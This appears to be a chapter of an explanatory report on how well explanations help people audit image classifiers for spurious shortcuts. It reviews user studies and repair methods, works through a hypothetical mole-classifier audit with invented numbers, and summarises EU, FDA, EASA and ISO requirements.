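*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people study five examples of a classifier's answers and then predict its answers for seven new images. Uninformative explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanation did. A real explanation can therefore be better than an uninformative one without being better than none, so experiments of this type need one control group that sees uninformative explanations and another that sees no explanations.

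### Is this label correct?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these studies, recruited 950 people on a crowdworking site, 50 for each of 19 experiments. They answered questions about single labels, and most knew little about machine learning. The study covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers that come with their own explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and shows it as a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from the training photographs.

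In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with the explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. The table shows how often people accepted the prediction.

| Explanation | When it was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
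| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Someone who ignored the explanations and accepted 70 percent of all predictions would score 70 in both columns, and the Grad-CAM group came close to that. People believed wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions whether or not they are right, but the experiment can't show that the explanations raised anyone's trust, because it had no group without them. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

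In a second task, people saw explanations for four possible labels of the same photograph and picked the label they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird photographs, people picked the correct label 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier had been right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it had been wrong. When asked instead which label the classifier had chosen for the misclassified birds, they were right 53.6 percent of the time. The maps gave people some information about which label the classifier preferred but didn't help them tell whether that label was correct, which is a bigger problem for users than for auditors.

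The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are more open to dispute. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to rate vague qualities on fine scales and were not shown the activation values these classifiers use to reach an answer.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included the missing control group. They asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 had correctly labelled photographs, either everyday ImageNet images or dogs labelled by breed. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. The control group saw nothing else, and each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation. One of these explanations was a sham, a map of the most eye-catching object made by a separate program that did not use the classifier.

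| Added to the label and score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (a map made by hiding pixels) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. On dogs, people did significantly worse with the perturbation maps or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. Lay people can't easily tell similar breeds apart, so three photographs of nearly the same dog tend to look like confirmation of the classifier's label.

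The classifier was wrong about two-thirds of these images, because a third were ordinary photographs it had mislabelled and the researchers had altered another third to fool it. Heat maps seemed more useful when the researchers considered only ordinary ImageNet photographs and weighted them by how often each type occurs. People with only the confidence score were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people with a heat map up to 88.8 percent. But the sham map, which ignores the classifier, came within about two points of the best one, so people probably benefit from having the object pointed out to them and not from learning how the classifier works.

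Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five given Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 percent, and the six given similar photographs averaged 76.7 percent. These groups were too small to support strong conclusions, and the study had no expert group without explanations.

### Trust that rises for right and wrong labels alike

Explanations can make people more accurate and less safe at the same time. Suppose that a person without explanations accepts 80 percent of a classifier's correct labels and 40 percent of its wrong ones. With explanations everything looks more convincing, and the person accepts 90 and 60 percent. These numbers are invented:

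| Classifier | Good decisions without explanations | Good decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 90 of 100 images | 72 accepted + 6 rejected = 78 | 81 accepted + 4 rejected = 85 |
| Right on 50 of 100 images | 40 accepted + 30 rejected = 70 | 45 accepted + 20 rejected = 65 |

In an experiment with the better classifier, explanations would appear to help, even though the person catches four of its ten errors with them instead of six. If those errors are missed cancers, the number caught is the result that matters. The same explanations would appear to do harm in an experiment with the worse classifier, which may be part of why results in this field disagree so much.

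Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations tended to accept more of the classifier's labels than the control group did, except for those shown a sham heat map, who rejected more. When dog photographs had been altered to fool the classifier, explanations tended to make people agree with its mistakes. The heat maps often marked a broad region of the dog's body, which fits almost any breed.

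Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of explanation in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Their classifiers first score a list of named concepts and then calculate the label from those scores. A person can read the list and, in some versions, change a score to see whether the label changes.

In their experiment with 104 lay people, the images were not photographs of anything natural but pictures of playing cards. The classifier recommended a move in blackjack. There were eight groups, two of which saw only the recommendation:

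| Classifier and display | Followed the classifier | Played the best move |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% accurate, recommendation only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| 98.9% accurate, with concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| 81.3% accurate, recommendation only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| 81.3% accurate, with concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Here explanations increased both trust and accuracy, and the differences were barely statistically significant when the researchers pooled the results for the two classifiers. Some of the benefit may have come from the classifier adding up the player's cards, because their total value was one of the concepts. Players who changed the concept scores followed the classifier more often than others but didn't play significantly better, so some of that extra trust was misplaced.

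The other experiment did use photographs. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with the help of a classifier that was right about seven of them. When they left the concept scores unchanged, they agreed with the classifier 81.8 percent of the time. When they changed a score, they agreed with its original answer 65.6 percent of the time, which is closer to its 70 percent accuracy. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that trying out changes helps people trust a classifier to the right degree. But the doctors chose when to change a score, and they may have done so mainly when they already had doubts. An agreement rate close to the classifier's accuracy also doesn't mean that they agreed with it when it was right. Every doctor saw concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

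### How accurate an explanation has to be

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled how well the explanations described the classifier, which none of the earlier experiments did. To do this, the researchers used wavy lines instead of photographs and a simulated AI instead of a real classifier. Each line had a small peak or valley hidden among random ones, and the AI assigned the line to class A if it contained the peak and class B if it contained the valley. A heat map marked where this feature was, and the researchers shifted the map sideways so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the correct stretch. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

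| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The heat maps became nearly useless somewhere between 100 and 70 percent correctness, but participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less. At 70 percent correctness, 40 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those with perfect heat maps.

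The last column is the most relevant to auditing, because an auditor has to say what a classifier relies on. Almost three-quarters of the participants couldn't do this even with perfect heat maps. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, only 12 described the right pattern. People would presumably do better with photographs, because snow is much easier to name than a bump in a random line, but tints and textures may be closer to the bumps in difficulty. Every group saw a heat map, so the study doesn't show whether a bad one is worse than none. The AI also followed the true rule throughout, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice a shortcut.

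### Practitioners looking for faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, set a task closer to an auditor's job. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to judge whether a classifier for ten species of bird was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults through the choice of training photographs. For example, every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and the classifier also recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water. The practitioners could use a confusion matrix, attribution maps, written lists of the features the classifier used and a page on what an expert would look for in each species.

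About two-thirds of the participants found faults. They identified 3.5 on average, with a fault counting as half a point if they offered no sensible repair, and the best participant found seven. These numbers don't measure what the explanations added, because there was no comparison group without explanations and the researchers brought up four of the failures after letting people explore.

The practitioners started from the errors in the confusion matrix and didn't think about faults behind correct answers unless the researchers nudged them, although a few found one by chance. Accuracy testing can't reveal these faults. Some practitioners assumed that any feature the classifier used for a correct answer must be a good one. One decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, found pictures of other species that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking. Only two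 of the 18 asked how the software made the attribution maps.

In other studies, people have a narrower task. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked which of the concepts used by two image classifiers were spurious and should be removed. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, so participants knew what kind of fault to look for. Furby and colleagues summarise earlier work in which removing the concepts that people picked worked better than removing random ones.

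An auditor could also read a written report on a classifier's likely biases. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that produces one. The software searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures to which the classifier confidently gives a chosen label. A language model then describes 50 such pictures and writes the report. The researchers tested the software on two classifiers that separate faces aged 20 to 29 from faces aged 50 to 59. One was trained on equal numbers of men and women, and the other on more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one.

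A hundred crowdworkers gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5 for accuracy. But they read in each question whether the classifier had a gender bias before judging whether the report had identified this correctly. The score therefore measures how well people thought the reports matched an answer they already had, not whether they would have discovered the bias by reading one. There was also no control group.

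A test without human participants provides better evidence for the reports. For 30 ImageNet labels, Carnemolla and colleagues added the main visual cue from the report to the image generator's instructions. The share of pictures that got the intended label rose from 64.7 to 81.1 percent, so the classifier responded to most of the cues.

### Ways to keep trust in check

One remedy is to show people a second classifier. In another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, this time with text instead of photographs, crowdworkers compared two programs that sort messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first scored 94.0 percent on its test set but only 57.3 percent on a new collection of websites, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. The researchers had removed many of these clues from the second program's training data, and it scored 88.6 percent on the test set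 and 69.0 percent on the websites. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong program. People who saw explanations of both side by side were good at picking the better one, though again there was no group without explanations.

A developer with no reliable classifier for comparison can still list beforehand the features the classifier ought to use. The examiner can then check a map against this list instead of accepting it because it looks plausible. All but one of the practitioners in the bird study used this kind of knowledge, and several quickly became suspicious of "cactus" and "water" in the lists of features. But they didn't consult the expert page consistently. Two of them worked out how two similar woodpeckers differ but missed another fault because they never looked up the pine grosbeak, whose males are red and females yellow.

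Numerical summaries guard against drawing conclusions from a few striking images. For instance, the bird study's software could report what share of the photographs labelled "gila woodpecker" had a cactus among the features, and how often those labels were correct. Only half of the participants used the search function that let them check a suspicion this way. Summaries also led to mistakes when people focused on a feature that occurred in very few images. In addition, the summaries depended on crowdworkers to name what the attribution maps had marked.

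Balayn and colleagues gave everyone the same tools, so nobody knows how much the expert page or the summaries improved the results. The skin classifier audit also had no comparison group of dermatologists working without altered images, and the only baseline for the crowdworkers who looked for planted triggers was guessing. Adebayo and colleagues included a group without explanations, but they collected ratings on a scale rather than verdicts.

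A direct test of inspection would randomly assign each auditor a sound or a faulty classifier, give half the auditors explanations and the other half only test results, and count how many in each group reach the right verdict. If explanations raised the share of right verdicts from 50 to 70 percent, a study would need about 93 auditors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Studies with 12 doctors or 18 practitioners are far too small to detect it reliably.

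## Using inspection in the decision to deploy

Nobody has compared auditors who inspect a classifier with auditors who see only test results, so no complete procedure for inspection before release has been proven to work. But the audits and experiments support individual steps, and a hypothetical mole classifier, with made-up numbers, can show how those steps fit together.

A company wants to sell the classifier to family doctors, who will photograph moles with a phone. They will refer patients to a dermatologist if the label is "malignant" and send them home if it is "benign". The doctors see 10,000 such patients a year, 200 of whom have melanoma. Without the classifier, they miss 30 of these cancers.

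The company tests the classifier on 2,000 photographs from a hospital archive. It catches 368 of 400 cancers and clears 1,520 of 1,600 harmless moles, so its accuracy is 94.4 percent. If it did equally well for the family doctors, it would miss 16 cancers a year, about half as many as the doctors miss now.

### Stating what the classifier may use

Before anyone looks at an attribution map, two dermatologists list the features the classifier is allowed to use, such as asymmetry, irregular borders and varied colour. They make a second list of features it must not use, which includes rulers, surgical ink, hair, plasters and the tint of the photograph. Features they can't agree on, such as brown spots on the surrounding skin, go on a third list. The company needs data from patients with and without melanoma to decide whether the classifier should be allowed to use these.

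The company also decides in advance that editing a forbidden feature may change at most 1 percent more labels than a similar edit that shouldn't affect them.

### Searching for other features and confirming them

The examiners now look for features that nobody listed. They sort attribution maps into groups, look at the photographs that most activate individual units, and ask the dermatologists to compare counterfactual images. They also run the classifier on thousands of photographs of skin without moles and look at the ones with the highest "malignant" scores.

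To estimate what the search misses, a colleague plants faults in five copies of the classifier and mixes them with five unaltered copies. The examiners find three of the five faults but miss the two involving a slight blur and a tint. The company therefore can't take a clean result as proof that the classifier ignores blur and tint.

In the real classifier, the search finds three features that the classifier may rely on: rulers, violet ink and hair. The examiners test each one by editing photographs and, for comparison, make an edit of the same size to an irrelevant part of the same photographs. Before the edits, the classifier had labelled all the harmless moles in this test "benign".

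| Edit | Labels changed | Labels changed by the control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the ruler from 300 photographs of cancers | 56 to "benign" | 3 |
| Add ink dots to 500 photographs of harmless moles | 35 to "malignant" | 5 |
| Draw hairs on 500 photographs of harmless moles | 6 to "malignant" | 5 |

The classifier relies on rulers and ink, but there is no good evidence that it relies on hair. The unedited photographs support the ruler result. The classifier caught 290 of the 300 cancers with a ruler beside them and 78 of the 100 without. Erasing the rulers reduced the number caught from 290 to 234, or 78 percent of the 300, which is the same rate as for the cancers photographed without a ruler.

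The examiners also switch off the unit that responds most strongly to rulers. Only 12 of the 300 labels change, so other units probably carry the same information. Removing this unit would therefore be a poor repair.

### Weighing the harm and retesting

Family doctors don't use rulers, so the classifier would probably catch only 78 percent of their patients' cancers. It would miss 44 a year instead of 16, more than the 30 the doctors miss on their own. Without the inspection, the company would have released it as an improvement.

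The ink matters much less. Suppose the doctors mark 1 percent of their patients with ink. After subtracting the control, ink changes 6 percent of the labels, so among 9,800 healthy patients it causes:

9,800 × 0.01 × 0.06 ≈ 6 unnecessary referrals a year

If missing a cancer is as bad as making 100 unnecessary referrals, the 28 extra missed cancers are as bad as 2,800 unnecessary referrals. The company has to fix the ruler problem, but it could reasonably release the classifier with a warning about ink.

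The company retrains the classifier after pasting rulers at random into photographs of both cancers and harmless moles. Erasing a ruler now changes 4 of 300 labels, compared with 3 for the control edit. Accuracy on the archive falls from 94.4 to 92.1 percent because rulers did help to predict cancer there. If the company had chosen between the two versions by accuracy alone, it would have kept the faulty one.

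However, ink dots now change 65 of 500 labels instead of 35. With the rulers no longer useful, the classifier relies more on the ink. The company retrains it again with both rulers and ink added at random, and the number falls to 6.

The examiners used the archive photographs to choose these repairs, so the final test needs new photographs, preferably from family doctors. The first 3,000 patients include 60 with cancer, and the classifier catches 53 of them, or 88 percent. With so few cancers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 94 percent, so the repaired classifier might be no better than the original. The company continues testing until it has 250 cancers, which takes about 12,500 patients in total. The classifier catches 220 of them, and the interval is now between 83 and 91 percent.

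The classifier would miss 24 cancers a year if it detected 88 percent of them, six fewer than the doctors miss, but 34 if it detected 83 percent, four more. A cautious clinic might therefore start by referring every patient whom either the doctor or the classifier suspects of having cancer, and count the extra referrals.

The company's report should give the version it tested, the edits it made and the results. It should also list what nobody examined. In this case, only 30 of the photographs showed dark skin, all of them came from two makes of phone, and the search was poor at finding blur and tint. If the company retrains the classifier or the doctors get new phones, the examiners can repeat the same edits with fairly little extra work.

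### How the repairs work

The most direct repair is to collect data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and retrain the classifier on it. For rulers, that means finding photographs of cancers without rulers. This can be slow, and it may not be enough. In the experiment with chest drains, a classifier trained on balanced data was only 56 percent accurate in its worst group.

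Delzer and Bender compared five methods for repairing an existing faulty classifier. Four of them need images labeled by both diagnosis and spurious feature, in groups such as "cancer, pink tint".

| Repair | What it does | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group | Group labels for a small balanced set |
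| Group DRO | Retrains all layers, giving more weight to groups with larger errors | Group labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC | Removes a concept direction from the activations | Labels for the feature in a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | Labels for the feature in a representative sample |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | An expert's verdict on each counterfactual image |

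P-ClArC illustrates how removing a feature inside the network can also damage relevant information. If a is a list of activations, v is the concept direction (with length 1) and z is the average activation without the spurious feature, the repaired activations are:

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

Suppose a layer has two units, with a = (3, 2), z = (1, 1) and a ruler direction of (0.6, 0.8). The part to remove has size 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the repaired activations are (1.8, 0.4). If the first unit also helps detect irregular borders, the repair has reduced that signal from 3 to 1.8. The repair is harmless only if the ruler direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for the diagnosis.

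CFKD instead alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the true label has changed too. If only the tint has changed, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The training set then has more examples in which the tint does not match the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender made four altered images for each original, so for a set of 1,000 images, an expert would have to judge 4,000 altered ones.

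### How the repairs compare

The table shows average accuracy over the four groups, followed by accuracy in the worst group. In the first tissue dataset, tint almost always matched the diagnosis. In the second, the healthy tissue was split evenly between the tints, and only the cancerous tissue was skewed toward one tint. The first four repairs used correct group labels.

| Repair | Tissue, both classes skewed | Tissue, one class skewed | Ovarian follicles |
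|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 / 9.2 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 63.2 / 23.0 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| CFKD | 78.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

The nine datasets also included faces and simple synthetic images. CFKD had the highest average on six of them and the second highest on two. But on the second tissue dataset it didn't help, and accuracy in the worst group fell. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered images and couldn't work out why, partly because judging them takes expertise in tissue samples.

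The study may favour CFKD, because Bender helped to devise it and because a classifier trained on balanced data stood in for the human expert. CFKD therefore benefited indirectly from balanced data that the other repairs didn't have. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, whereas its developers recommend using images that the classifier hasn't seen. In most of the datasets that meant only 32 images, and the classifier already labelled nearly all of them correctly, so DFR could learn little from them.

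Correct group labels are also hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with spectral relevance analysis, which sorts attribution maps into groups. It worked well when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. In a dataset of faces with a watermark of varying transparency, the software assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only six belonged there. For blond hair and gender, they got no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the groups by hand on a plot.

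Wrong labels can make a repair harmful. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 percent with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8 percent with labels from the maps.

Choosing the best version of a repair was also difficult. In every dataset except the follicles, the validation set had only two images from each of the rarest groups, so accuracy in those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The follicle validation set was larger, but its results were still misleading. The version of P-ClArC that did best in validation scored 76.6 percent on the test images, while another version, which estimated the concept direction differently, scored 81.1 percent.

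These results come from one network design and tasks with two labels, and most of the training sets had just 800 images. They are a reason to try several repairs and to keep enough images from the rare groups to compare those repairs, but they don't show which repair is best in general.

### SpuFix

Neuhaus and colleagues, who found bird feeders behind the label "hummingbird", also proposed a repair that needs no retraining. Their method splits the score for a label into contributions from separate components. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of every component that people have marked as spurious, if it is positive:

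new score = old score − sum of max(0, αₗ) over the spurious components

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9.0 for "hummingbird" and 6.0 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 4.5 to the "hummingbird" score. The repair removes that contribution, which lowers the "hummingbird" score to 4.5, so the classifier labels the photograph "bee".

The repair also works on other ImageNet classifiers, without anyone having to label the photographs again. For each spurious component, the software finds the direction in the new network whose activity correlates most strongly with that component over the training photographs of the class.

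The table repeats the AUC test from the researchers' audit, in which a lower value means heavier reliance on the spurious feature.

| Classifier | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the features | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| BEiT-L | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

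The improvement is large for the network in which the researchers found the features and for another adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose AUC rose from 0.651 to 0.764. The ordinary networks improve only a little but lose almost no accuracy. Some of the accuracy that the first ResNet-50 lost may not have been worth keeping. In some test photographs labelled "puck", for example, the puck is outside the cropped picture, so the classifier could only have been right by relying on the surroundings.

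SpuFix can correct only the features on its list. A company with a mole classifier would first have to find the ruler component, which is harder than correcting it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes another correction method, in which people edit sparse autoencoder features to reduce a vision transformer's reliance on spurious correlations.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

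In the mole example, the classifier relied more on ink after the company removed its reliance on rulers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found the same pattern in experiments with pictures of cars, made so that both the background and a second object usually went with the label. Several methods that reduced reliance on one of these features increased reliance on the other.

A repair that stops a classifier from relying on one feature can shift its reliance to another, because training still rewards any feature that predicts the label. If rulers and ink both appear more often in the archive's images of cancer, a classifier repaired to ignore rulers can use ink instead. An examiner who repeats only the ruler test will conclude that the repair worked. All the earlier editing tests therefore need repeating after each repair, including those for features that had seemed harmless.

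Each of Delzer and Bender's datasets had only one known shortcut, so they couldn't measure this effect. But their maps revealed other, unintended shortcuts. In one tissue dataset, the few images with a black bar across them were all of healthy tissue. In the face images, background colour seemed to correlate with hair colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and didn't check whether the repairs made the classifiers rely on them more.

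A repair can also hide a shortcut from the inspection method without removing it. After Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 units in a melanoma classifier, it still reacted to a red tint, but someone who looked only at those units would have seen no problem. It's therefore safer to check a repair with a method that didn't guide it, such as editing images.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models people can understand directly instead of adding explanations to black boxes. A separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, or it would be the same model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10 percent. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Her strongest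 examples used tables of data such as criminal records, where each input already has a meaning. Because a single pixel has no such meaning, a readable image classifier first has to turn pixels into something people can name.

Concept bottleneck models, the type that Furby and colleagues tested with doctors, do this in two stages. One network scores the named concepts, and a second, usually simple model calculates the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues compared the accuracy of this design with that of an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, it predicted the severity of arthritis about as well. On photos of 200 bird species, its best version was about 80 percent accurate, compared with 82.5 percent for the ordinary network.

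Developers also need labels for the concepts, and the bird model used 112 concepts. If the concepts leave out a useful feature, the model either loses accuracy or has to pass that information through some other way.

An examiner can look through the training patches that a prototype network such as ProtoPNet uses for comparison, and if one of them shows a ruler, the examiner can see the shortcut directly. *This Looks Like That* (2019), which introduced ProtoPNet, reported that it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on birds than the same networks without prototypes.

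The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a score can carry more information than its name suggests. For example, a network might score "irregular border" at 0.95 when there is a ruler in the photograph and 0.85 when there isn't. A doctor would read both as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated this leakage. In one experiment, the concept scores helped predict the label even though the concepts had nothing to do with the images.

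Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but it would not fix a more basic fault, which is that a score may not measure the concept it is named after. If most moles with irregular borders were photographed with a ruler, the network may have learned to score "irregular border" by detecting the ruler. The second stage would still be perfectly readable and would seem to use a sound medical reason.

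Prototype networks have a similar weakness because the network determines which patches count as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) found that image compression, which people barely notice, could change these similarities considerably.

A readable design makes an examiner's work easier, although the examiner still has to edit the image, as with an ordinary network. When the examiner erases a ruler from the image, the changes in the concept scores show which concept depends on it, whereas an ordinary network shows only whether the label changes.

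### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement. The requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

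The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. Information relevant to explaining the output is required only "where applicable".

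Developers also have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes the general logic of the system, the main design choices, the "relevance of the different parameters", the test data and signed test reports. A developer could describe how a network was designed and trained without finding out what it had learned, and the list doesn't clearly rule this out.

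The Act requires performance evidence and information for users, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to search a classifier for shortcuts. Inspection can help a developer comply. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explanation methods for several parts of Article 13. Inspection can also reveal problems that the developer must then disclose. If the company in the mole example knows that its classifier misses more cancers in images without a ruler, it has to say so in the instructions. A company that never looked could say it didn't know, though an authority might reply that the problem was foreseeable.

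### Medical devices, aircraft and cars

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on devices that contain AI. Such guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it when they apply to sell a device. The draft recommends testing on data that is independent of the training data and reporting results for relevant groups of patients. It also recommends describing the model, including its inputs and features, and telling users about its limitations. A manufacturer could include an audit for shortcuts, but the draft doesn't require one for approval.

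Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems mostly don't apply to them directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to asking for inspection. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for pilots during a flight from those for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Under the paper, applicants should identify who needs an explanation and document the methods that provide it. In November 2025, EASA issued a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

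The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Developers who follow it make a reasoned argument that their system is safe enough, supported by evidence about its data, design and testing. They could include inspection in that evidence, but they have considerable freedom to choose what to use.

| Text | Legal force | Performance evidence | Information for users | Inspection of what the model learned |
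|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Required | Not explicitly required |
| FDA draft guidance | Not binding | Recommended | Recommended | Optional |
| EASA concept paper | Not binding | Expected | Expected | Expected where someone needs an explanation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Expected | Part of the safety process | Optional |

### What approved devices disclose

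Surveys suggest that buyers often can't find basic test information. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined public FDA summaries for 130 devices. For 93 devices, the summary didn't report evaluation at more than one site, so a buyer couldn't tell whether the device had been tested at a site like their own clinic.

More recent summaries have similar gaps. Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). About 47 percent of the summaries omitted the study design, 53 percent omitted the size of the training set, and more than 95 percent omitted demographic information.

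In *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues scored the public documents for 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe. The scores measured how much the documents disclosed about matters such as training data, limitations and ethical considerations. They ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent, with a median of 29.1.

Manufacturers may give regulators much more information than they publish, so these surveys don't show how thoroughly anyone tested the devices. But a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier relies on rulers or chest drains will probably have to ask the manufacturer, or edit some of its own images and see whether the classifier's labels change.
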